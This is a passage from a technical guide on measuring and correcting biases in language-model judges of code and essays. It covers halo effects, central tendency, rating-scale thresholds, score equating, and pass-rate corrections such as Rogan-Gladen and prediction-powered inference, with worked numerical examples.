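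In either set, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two humans. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was unplanned and was made only after the first result was known.

Another reason not to trust the reversal is that the human raters' residual correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 between the two analyses, even though their scores were the same. This probably happened because the two humans were outnumbered. When the analysis included only them, it counted any impression they shared as quality. With eleven language models added, the estimated quality mostly reflected the models' scores, and the humans' shared view ended up in their residuals. If so, the second comparison was unfair to the humans. Either way, we can't compare residual correlations from different panels, or use a figure from essays to predict the correlations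 for judges of code.

### Criteria that collapse into one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied four older judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat questions. In a single reply, each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the five criteria provide little more information than one.

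These are raw correlations, so they can't show how much of the overlap is illusory. A strong chat model may really give answers that are better in most ways. The judges' instructions also encouraged some overlap by stating that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five scores explain the overall verdict. In the simpler of their two models, the verdict is a weighted sum:

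verdict = constant + sum of (weight of criterion × score on criterion) + error

Even with their squares and products added, the five rubric scores left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the figure was about 90%. This is a different problem from halo, because if a single impression determined both the scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict almost perfectly. The unexplained variance could be noise or come from considerations outside the rubric.

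For code, the simplest way around this is to calculate the overall verdict from the criterion scores instead of asking the grader for it. Raghavendra and colleagues' weighted checklist already does this. This makes the total follow the rubric, but it does not remove halo from the individual scores.

### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

When a language model scores a whole rubric in one reply, the earlier scores are in its context when it generates the later ones, so a high score for correctness can influence the score for security. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this, but a general bias in favor of a patch may still raise every score.

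Sunkavalli tested separate calls with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory, and some of the drop may come from the random error that each separate call adds, which weakens the correlations even if the judge's overall impression influences the scores as much as before. Scores with less halo also aren't necessarily more accurate.

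Evidence on other kinds of text suggests that scoring each criterion in a separate call changes less than one might hope. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, scoring criteria in isolation changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of the chat models mostly unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three language-model judges score essays, chatbot replies and other human-labeled material, both with all criteria in one call and with a separate call for each. With either method, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on criteria with graded levels. Separate calls raised the number of requests from 1,021 to 5,003 and roughly tripled the text the judges read. The extra work could be a bigger problem for code if the judge has to explore the codebase again for every criterion.

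No published study appears to have measured residual halo in judges of code. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of separate calls in *Rubric Is All You Need*. They graded 80 student Java programs with a 35-mark rubric that split the task into small steps. Each step earned full marks or none.

| | Whole rubric in one call | One step per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference from the human grade, as a share of the scale | +8.2% | −32.9% |
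| Correlation with the human grade | 0.912 | 0.742 |

With separate calls, programs scored 11.5 marks too low on average. Pathak and colleagues explain that the judge was stricter when given only one step, and tended to give a zero unless the code fully met that step. Correcting for severity would fix the average but not the lower correlation.

The separate calls may have reduced halo and still agreed less with the human graders. The same two people graded every step of a program, so their marks may also contain some halo, which a judge that reads the whole rubric could reproduce.

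Another possible reason is that a judge given only one step has no information about what the other steps cover. One student in the data set created a list in a way that Java does not allow. The human graders took off one mark for that step and gave the other eight. A judge given only the last step, returning the complete list, might reasonably deduct another mark because the list was never created properly. Giving the judge the full rubric but asking it to score only one criterion might prevent this, though that is untested here.

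The older *AIME* (2024) was more favourable to separate evaluation. Several evaluators with different instructions found more errors in generated code than a single evaluator did. But several evaluators also have more chances to find a bug, so the improvement may come from the extra calls rather than from separating the criteria.

### Narrow criteria and tests

A narrower question should leave less room for a general impression. A judge can answer "Does the patch put user input into a database query without escaping it?" by checking the code, whereas a security score from 0 to 3 depends much more on overall judgement. The effect on halo is an inference, because the evidence for this on code concerns accuracy. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) reports that judges did well on subtasks with objectively checkable answers but poorly at picking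 out high-quality code from programs that all worked.

Readability seems especially hard to judge. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, cites a benchmark in which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older statistical model reached 0.31 for Java. Halo could explain these weak correlations, but so could noise or a different standard of readability.

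Yes-or-no questions can still produce systematic errors. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's data sets, every judge said too often that chatbot replies were understandable and too rarely that they used the knowledge provided. These errors are in opposite directions, so halo is an unlikely cause, and splitting up the rubric would probably not remove them.

Where tests exist, they are the best way to grade correctness, because a judge's impression of a patch cannot change their results. Seeing those results could still influence the judge's other scores, so it makes sense to hide them from the calls that grade readability and scope, though no one has shown that this precaution works on code. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, several benchmarks of code quality depend on correctness, so a bad patch that passes weak tests can distort the quality results as well.

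## Central tendency and the use of the rating scale

Judge C in the invented table gave the same average score as the expert, but its scores varied half as much (a standard deviation of 0.58 compared with 1.15). A facet model can describe this error only if it lets judges differ in how they use the scale.

### Thresholds that spread apart

The facet model can do this by giving each judge its own thresholds:

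log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − this judge's threshold_k

A judge that overuses the middle of the scale gives the top score only to unusually good patches and the bottom score only to unusually bad ones. Its highest threshold is therefore high and its lowest threshold is low, so central tendency appears as widely spaced thresholds.

Suppose a judge scores patches from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. A weak patch, 1.5 logits below the judge's severity, averages 0.52, and a strong patch, 1.5 logits above it, averages 2.48. If the thresholds double to −2, 0 and 2, the averages become 0.80 and 2.20. A patch exactly at the judge's severity averages 1.50 either way, so the judge has not become stricter or more lenient.

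An erratic judge can produce almost the same averages. The table shows how three judges of equal severity would score the strong patch. The erratic one has the ordinary thresholds but a consistency of 0.5 in Uto and Ueno's model.

| Judge | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 2.48 |
| Central tendency | 0.4% | 12.2% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 2.20 |
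| Erratic | 4.7% | 16.3% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 2.19 |

The judge with central tendency usually gives the strong patch a 2 and almost never a 0. The erratic judge gives the same patch a 3 more often than any other score, but a 0 about one time in 21. Distinguishing the two errors requires the full distribution of scores, not just the average scores for good and bad patches.

### Why infit misses central tendency

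Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, use a model that describes a rater's central tendency with one number instead of a full set of thresholds:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − centrality × threshold_k

A centrality of 1 gives the ordinary facet model, and a centrality of 2 doubles the thresholds, as in the example. Values below 1 pull the thresholds together, which describes a rater who overuses the ends of the scale. The model estimates severity and centrality at the same time and corrects the quality estimates for both. In an earlier study that Jin and Eckes cite, adding centrality changed examinees' ranks by about five places on average in a writing exam and three in a speaking exam.

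Many analysts have instead looked for central tendency in the infit statistic, on the theory that a rater who always gives middling scores is too predictable and will have a low infit. Jin and Eckes tested this on simulated scores from 25 raters with known centralities between 0.17 and 3.69. The raters scored 1,000 examinees on four criteria, two of them easy and two hard.

When the criteria had difficulties of −1 and 1, the correlation between infit and true centrality was −0.71, roughly as the theory predicts. It was −0.04 at difficulties of −1.5 and 1.5, and +0.60 at −2 and 2. The average infit of the rater with the strongest central tendency rose from 0.90 to 1.45, so an analyst looking for low values would have missed that rater.

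A judge that gives only 1s and 2s can have an infit below or above 1, depending on how much the criteria differ in difficulty. Suppose it grades a patch of quality 0. If all criteria have a difficulty of 0, the ordinary model predicts an average of 1.50, so every score is half a point off and the infit is about 0.32. If half the criteria are instead two logits easier and half are two logits harder, the model predicts 2.67 on the easy ones and 0.33 on the hard ones. Even if the judge gives 2s on the easy criteria and 1s on the hard ones, its scores vary less than the model predicts, and its infit is about 1.46.

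Two other statistics worked much better, with correlations of about 0.98 in absolute value at all three levels of difficulty. One is the standard deviation of a rater's own thresholds. The other is the correlation between a rater's residuals and the scores the ordinary model predicts, which is negative for a central rater because such a rater scores strong work lower than predicted and weak work higher. The standard deviation of the raw scores did almost as well (−0.93 to −0.96) and requires no model, but it compares raters fairly only if they graded similar work.

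The simulation favours these methods because the centrality model itself generated the scores. But infit also did badly on a real speaking exam, where 31 raters used both a three-point and a four-point scale. Raters' infit values on the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.09), while the correlation for the spread of their thresholds was 0.57. The very low infit values in Sunkavalli's essay audit are therefore not evidence of central tendency on their own.

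### Do models avoid the ends of the scale?

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score 597 clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it did poorly at both ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, it scored 57 as 1. Of the roughly 100 with a human score of 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5.

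Errors at the end of a scale can only go inward, so any imperfect grader will show some central tendency. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained an image model on human scores. It erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, while GPT-5 did so on 34.0%.

At the low end, GPT-5's scores do look like central tendency. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1. At the high end, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, more 5s than it gave to drawings that deserved a 5. GPT-5 apparently could not tell a 4 from a 5, and changing its thresholds would not fix that. Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-5 can give 5s but avoids giving them. However, a judge with a high top threshold would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

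Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52% but raised the share of correct 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language made GPT-5 worse, so caution about medical topics probably isn't the cause.

Other judges cluster their scores away from the middle of the scale. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' scores with workers' ratings, a Llama model gave nearly everything an 8. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 answers from a Thai bar exam on a scale with half points and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its average over a larger set of 150 gradings was 5.03, a score it almost never gave.

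### Disordered thresholds

Thresholds should rise along the scale, since a 2 should require higher quality than a 1. If the step from 0 to 1 has a threshold of 1 and the step from 1 to 2 has a threshold of −1, a score of 1 is more likely than a 0 only when quality is above 1, and more likely than a 2 only when quality is below −1. Quality can't be both, so 1 is never the most likely score. Measurement researchers call such thresholds disordered. Disordered thresholds suggest that the middle category does not work as a step between its neighbours.

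Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a facet model to the hate-speech ratings of nine language models alone. Most questions offered five answers. The thresholds rose in order for four questions, including those on sentiment and respect, but followed no consistent order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

The models still agreed with one another fairly well on two of these. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for dehumanization and 0.76 for violence, both higher than among human raters. For genocide it was only 0.55. Raters can agree because they all skip the same middle answers, so agreement does not show that a scale works. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes a similar point about yes-or-no questions: a judge that almost always answers yes will almost always agree with itself.

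The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers. In the hate-speech data, the genocide question had already been reduced to two answers because people did not use all five properly. Some questions about code may have the same problem. For example, a patch either escapes user input or it doesn't, so five degrees of agreement that it does are unlikely to mean five different things.

Offering more categories doesn't guarantee finer scores. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 candidate answers for use as training data. A 0–100 scale carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale.

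### Compression and regression to the mean

Sunkavalli's audit seems to show strong compression. On the 1,000-point scale of the Brazilian essays, the judges on average scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

But even a judge with no central tendency would produce a pattern like this, because human scores contain error. The essays with the highest human scores include many that their grader scored too high by chance. Another grader will score those essays lower on average, and will score the lowest-rated essays higher. This regression to the mean can be large. In one set of essays that Rao and Callison-Burch analyzed, when one person rated two essays a point apart, another person rated them only half a point apart on average.

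A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean could explain most of the Brazilian result. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, which puts the strongest and weakest fifths roughly 500 points apart. The judges put them about 220 points apart, and a second human grader as noisy as the raters in Rao and Callison-Burch's data would put them about 250 apart. Sunkavalli therefore treats the 62 and 216 points as inflated upper bounds.

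The English essays allow a better test because two human raters scored each one independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score, then compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. The first rater's errors affect which group an essay lands in but not the scores being compared. The judges' and second rater's scores therefore regress toward the mean alike, and the grouping does not cause any difference between them that still changes with essay quality.

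Compression remained in two of the four sets. In both, all eleven judges became stricter relative to the second rater as the essays improved, with a median slope of 14% of the scale's range in one set and 27% in the other. The third set showed no compression. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the pattern reversed (a median of 8%), so the judges spread the essays further apart than the human rater did. As a control, Sunkavalli replaced the judges with the first rater. The slopes in the two sets with compression then had the opposite sign, so the method does not create compression by itself.

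Even when a judge's scores really are compressed, central tendency may not be the cause, because erratic scoring also narrows the gap between strong and weak work. In either case, a constant correction for severity would leave the best essays scored too low and the worst too high.

### The evidence on code

Studies of code give little sign of central tendency so far. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* rates programs from 0 to 5 by how much work they need before release. A program rated 5 needs no work, a 3 works but needs major restructuring, a 2 has a bug with a small fix, and a 0 is not worth repairing. The 1,632 programs with a true score of at least 1 averaged 2.94. Two older models, each tested with three grading methods, showed severity by giving these programs average scores between 1.39 and 2.36.

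The benchmark's figures can also be used to test for central tendency. They include the earth mover's distance, which is how far the judge's scores would have to move, on average, to match the true distribution. If a judge gave too few high scores and too few low ones, some scores would have to move up and others down, and this distance would exceed the difference between the judge's average score and the true average. For five of the six combinations of model and method, the distance and the difference match to within 0.001 points, so the scores would have to move only upward. These judges were so severe that the test could still miss some central tendency.

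One small study found the opposite of compression. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a person rated 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained raw code recovered from a compiled program and the same code after a language model had cleaned it up. The person rated the cleaned version 1.25 points more useful on average. The judge's gap was 2.8 times as large, although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.77. With only one human rater, it is unclear whether the judge exaggerated the gap or the person understated it.

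### Prompt variants as test items

A judge's thresholds may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* examines this with a graded response model. Instead of comparing neighbouring scores, as a facet model does, it gives the probability of reaching at least a certain score:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − threshold_k)))

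The threshold for a score of k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving k or more. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with quality. The thresholds in this model always rise with k, because a score of at least 3 can't be more likely than a score of at least 2, so the model can't be used to detect disordered categories.

The researchers gave each judge the same texts or images with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They treated the versions like four questions on an exam. In their statistical model, each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but the quality of a text or image is the same in all four, so they can attribute changes in the scores to the prompt.

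They then applied two tests. The first requires the variation in quality among texts with the same score to be similar for all four prompts (a standard deviation of at most 10% of the mean). The second requires at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates to reflect differences between texts rather than uncertainty.

None of the seven judges, all now older models, passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o did best on summaries. It passed both tests on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed the first test on coherence. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. Switching from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability on three dialogue criteria from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

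High reliability here mostly means that a judge repeats itself, since four nearly identical prompts are close to four calls to the same judge.

The researchers also compared judges with people by measuring the gap in estimated quality between the highest-scored and lowest-scored texts. The gap was nearly always wider for the judges, up to 4.4 times as wide for images. A judge that gave its highest and lowest scores only to a few extreme cases would produce a wider gap, so the result is compatible with central tendency but does not prove it.

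### Verdicts without a middle

A pass-or-fail verdict has only one threshold, so there is no middle to overuse. The graded response model then reduces to two numbers for each prompt, a threshold and a discrimination. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has a similar pair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines them for models that oversee other models' work. Sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them:

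sensitivity = z(share of bad code rejected) − z(share of good code rejected)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of bad code rejected) + z(share of good code rejected)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A more negative criterion means that the judge rejects more readily. The C++ results from Moon and colleagues give these values:

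| Judge | Bad code rejected | Good code rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 10.5% | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.3% | 34.8% | 1.21 | −0.21 |

With 200 programs of each kind, the difference in sensitivity could easily be chance, but the difference in criterion is much too large for that. If GPT-4o kept its sensitivity and adopted Claude's criterion, it would accept about 70% of the correct programs and 17% of the incorrect ones. Its Youden index would rise from 0.48 to 0.53, although it would be no better at detecting bugs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that the index describes a judge at one cutoff, so it depends partly on where that cutoff is set.

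This calculation assumes that the quality the judge perceives in good and bad code follows two normal distributions with equal variance. Testing that assumption takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. A rating scale provides several pairs because each step acts as a separate threshold, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out for confidence ratings.

A judge can also be good at some distinctions between programs and bad at others. On the yes-or-no tasks in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, most judges scored above 0.75 at separating hopeless programs from the rest, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simplest grading method scored 0.35 to 0.40 at separating working programs from broken ones. The poor code-quality results mentioned earlier were about 0.15 at best.

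Pass-or-fail verdicts also produce many ties. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, candidates tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of the prompts, which left the final choice to chance. A team that picks the best of 16 patches would have the same problem if several passed. But when Gondara and colleagues trained models on the answers that each format selected, they detected no advantage for any format.

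Some rating scales give judges a middle option for doubtful cases. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges rated agents' tool calls 0, 0.5 or 1, and GPT-5.4 chose 0.5 in 28.2% of cases. When the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail, the new ranking of the judges was almost uncorrelated with the original (rank correlation 0.03). They take this as proof that the middle verdict carries information. But their conversion counted every 0.5 as a correct answer, which rewards judges for hedging. A fairer test would ask the judges for a pass or a fail from the start.

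## Correcting scores with labelled examples

A facet model can estimate how severe judges are relative to one another, but not how far all of them are from the truth. For that, a team needs labelled patches, whose quality it knows from a good test run or an expert's review. Comparing the labels with the judge's scores gives an estimate of the judge's error, which the team can then remove from its other scores. If the labels are wrong, the corrections will be wrong too.

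How much this correction helps depends on whether the team wants to estimate the share of an agent's patches that are good, rank several agents, or decide whether a particular patch is good.

### Severity and rankings

Correcting for a single judge's constant severity cannot change how it ranks the agents. Suppose a judge gives three agents average scores of 6.2, 5.8 and 5.1, and the labels show that it scores one point too low. The corrected averages are 7.2, 6.8 and 6.1, in the same order.

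Correcting for a judge's severity can change the ranking if the agents had different judges. If the first agent's judge was half a point too lenient, that agent's corrected average is 5.7, and it drops from first place to last. Severity also matters when patches must reach a cutoff score. In the invented table, judge A rejected every patch because its scores were all too low.

Pass-or-fail verdicts behave in a similar way. If a judge has the same error rates for every agent, Li shows that the gap it reports between two agents is the true gap multiplied by its Youden index. With an index of 0.6, a true gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6. Dividing by 0.6 restores the size of the gap but does not change which agent is ahead. It doesn't make the evidence any stronger either, because it stretches the margin of error by the same factor. (The section on judge error that changes with the coding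 agent covers what happens when the error rates differ.)

In Sunkavalli's essay audit, removing severity did not clearly change the ranking of the judges themselves either. The largest reversal was 0.029 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the human scores, which is below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance.

### Moving scores onto the reference scale

The simplest correction for scaled scores is a mean offset. The team subtracts the reference average from the judge's average on the labelled patches, then subtracts that difference from every judge score.

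Linear equating also corrects the spread:

corrected score = reference mean + (reference standard deviation / judge's standard deviation) × (score − judge's mean)

Equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same percentile rank. If 30% of the judge's scores are at or below 6, and 30% of the reference scores are at or below 7, then a judge's score of 6 becomes a 7. This can correct a judge that is harsh in one part of the scale and lenient in another.

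Judge C, whose scores vary too little, gave the four patches in the invented table totals of 10, 10, 7 and 9, compared with the expert's 11, 10, 7 and 8.

| Judge C's total | After mean offset | After linear equating | After equipercentile equating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

If a patch needs a score of 9 to pass, only the equipercentile method agrees with the expert in rejecting patch 4. But it does so by copying the expert's scores for four patches, which are too few to expect the mapping to hold for a fifth.

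Sunkavalli tried all three methods on the Brazilian essays, which are scored on a 1,000-point scale. Each of 200 random splits used some essays as anchors and 400 others as the test set. With 100 anchors, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 160 with a mean offset, 154 with linear equating and 178 with equipercentile equating. The difference between 160 and 154 could be due to chance.

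All three results are still far from zero because severity is only part of the error. For each judge:

typical error² = offset² + scatter²

Nova Lite had a typical error of 216 points and a mean offset of 148, so removing the offset would reduce its error to about 157. Llama 3.3 had a typical error of 183 and an offset of only 30, so the same correction would reduce its error to about 180. Correcting for the mean offset therefore helps severe judges a lot but makes almost no difference for a judge like Llama.

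Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. Let s be the standard deviation of the human scores and r the judge's correlation with them. If a correction gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human scores, the typical error is:

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

If it uses the straight line that minimises the error, the typical error is:

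s × √(1 − r²)

With s at about 180 and an average r of 0.515, these come to 177 and 154, almost exactly the audit's figures for equipercentile and linear equating. So equipercentile equating would probably have done badly with any number of anchors. The match also suggests that the audit fitted its line by least squares instead of matching the spread, since the textbook version of linear equating should also have come to about 177.

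A least-squares line reduces error by pulling every score toward the average. This works well for predicting a single essay's score, but it makes strong and weak work look more alike than they are.

### What calibration does at a cutoff

Sunkavalli also set a passing score of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, the most severe of the inexpensive judges.

| Correction | Should pass but fail | Should fail but pass | All wrong verdicts | Error in the pass rate |
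| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% | −55 points |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% | +6 points |
| Linear | 10% | 16% | 26% | +6 points |
| Equipercentile | 14% | 14% | 28% | 0 points |

The percentages are shares of all essays. A mean offset removes most of the false failures, but 26% of the essays still get the wrong verdict, so Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Equipercentile equating makes slightly more mistakes, but its false passes and false failures cancel out, so the overall pass rate is right. That made it the best of the three methods for estimating how many essays pass, at least for this judge and cutoff, although it was the least accurate at scoring single essays.

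The human reference also contains errors, which may account for some of the 26%. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli used a second trained rater as the standard. Uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

Improving individual scores takes very few anchors. When scores were corrected by a mean offset, the typical error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A scatter of about 159 points in the individual errors explains all three figures. With 10 anchors, the estimated offset is wrong by about 159/√10 = 50 points, but because errors combine as squares, this raises the typical error only from 159 to √(159² + 50²) = 167 points.

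An error in the offset matters more for an agent's average score than for the score of a single patch, because the scatter mostly cancels over many patches but the offset error affects them all equally. On the essay scale, the average would be off by about 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100.

### Recovering the true pass rate

The oldest correction for pass-or-fail verdicts comes from disease screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

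Suppose a judge passes 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones. If t is the true share of good patches, the judge's pass rate is:

pass rate = 0.9 × t + 0.3 × (1 − t) = 0.3 + 0.6 × t

If the judge passes 60% of an agent's patches, then 0.6 × t = 0.3, and t is 50%. In general:

true rate = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / Youden index

The raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the patches are good and too low when more than 75% are. At exactly 75%, the bad patches this judge passes offset the good patches it fails.

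The formula can give impossible results. If the judge passed only 20% of the patches, the estimate would be −17%. Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0 and 1, but an estimate well outside that range suggests that the error rates are wrong for these patches.

The corrected rate gives little information about any one patch. Out of 1,000 patches, this judge accepts 450 good ones and 150 bad ones. The team learns that a quarter of the accepted patches are bad, but not which ones. It also learns that 50 of the 400 rejected patches are good, so human reviewers with time to check only one group would find more of the judge's mistakes among the accepted patches.

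### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use separate error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled patches and subtracts the judge's average excess on the labelled ones:

true rate = pass rate on unlabelled patches − (pass rate − true rate) on labelled patches

Suppose the team labels 200 randomly chosen patches and finds that 100 are good, while the judge passes 120. The judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high. If it passes 62% of the unlabelled patches, the corrected estimate is that 52% of them are good. The same method works for average scores on a scale, where the correction subtracts the average difference between the judge's scores and the labels.

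A refinement called PPI++ lets the team decide how much to trust the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it in this form:

estimate = true rate on labelled patches + w × (pass rate on unlabelled patches − pass rate on labelled patches)

With w = 0, the estimate comes from the labels alone. With w = 1, the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference. With w = 1 / Youden index, it becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided both error rates come from the same labelled patches. PPI++ uses the w that makes the estimate most precise.

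If there are many more unlabelled patches than labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is:

[t × (1 − t) + w² × p × (1 − p) − 2 × w × t × (1 − t) × Youden index] / number of labels

Here p is the judge's pass rate. The table applies this formula to two judges, assuming that each has 200 randomly chosen labels and that half of the patches are good. Judge 1 is the judge from the example. Judge 2 passes 90% of good patches and 66% of bad ones, close to the median rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash on coding agents' patches in Li's study.

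| Method | w for judge 1 | Estimate for judge 1 | 95% margin, judge 1 | 95% margin, judge 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 0 | 50.0% | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 51.3% | ±5.5 points | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 52.0% | ±6.0 points | ±7.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 53.3% | ±8.9 points | ±22.9 points |

For judge 1, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than counting the good patches among the 200 labelled ones. For judge 2, it is nearly useless, and even ordinary prediction-powered inference is worse than using that count alone. PPI++ is the best choice for both judges, but for judge 2 it is barely better than the count.

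Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the labels are a random sample and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. In their simulations with 20, 100 or 200 labels, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge was right 60% of the time.

They also tried the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with 41 to 49 labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. The labels alone should give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges do not seem to have helped.

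Lee and colleagues work out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, their condition requires a Youden index of at least 0.71. The judges of short programs in Farrag's experiment would meet this condition. GPT-4o, with an index of 0.48 on Moon and colleagues' C++ programs, would not, and neither would the judges in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, whose indices never exceeded 0.15.

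### When the labels come from another batch

One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it stays accurate when the share of good patches changes but the judge's error rates don't. Suppose the 200 labelled patches are from last month, when half were good, and 80% of this month's are good. Judge 1 will pass 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 78% of the new ones. Rogan-Gladen gives (78 − 30) / 60 = 80%, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's excess of 10 points and gives 68%. PPI++ with the w from the table gives about 61%.

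The judge's excess depends on the mix of good and bad patches, but its two error rates need not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using PPI++ with labels from another model's work requires setting w to 1 / Youden index, which turns it back into Rogan-Gladen. The choice of method therefore depends on where the labels come from. If they are a random sample of the patches in question, PPI++ is better. If they are older, only Rogan-Gladen can be right, and only if the error rates have stayed the same. Carrying error rates over from one coding agent to another is risky, for the reasons given in the section on judge error that changes with the coding agent.

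No correction method works well with a very poor judge. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where the true difference in accuracy was 4.8 points. One judge had a Youden index of only 0.09 for one of the models. Even with separate labels for each model, the Rogan-Gladen interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The PPI++ interval was much narrower, at 5.9 to 23.7 points, but excluded the true value.

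### Working with few labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each agent or version being compared, and the accompanying software refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15. The value of adding a judge to those labels follows from its squared correlation with them, r²:

effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / all patches))

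Judge 1 has an r² of 0.375, so using it with labels for 30 of the 500 patches gives about the same precision as 46 labels without a judge. Judge 2 has an r² of 0.08, so using it with the same 30 labels is equivalent to having about 33. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if it is below 0.2.

The labelled patches must be a random sample. If reviewers label only the patches that look suspicious, the judge's error on those patches is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. The team also has to tune the judge's prompt on other patches, because a prompt adjusted to fit the labelled ones will make the judge look more accurate than it is. If a judge agrees with all 20 labels, the correction treats it as perfect. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up cases for each version, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected.

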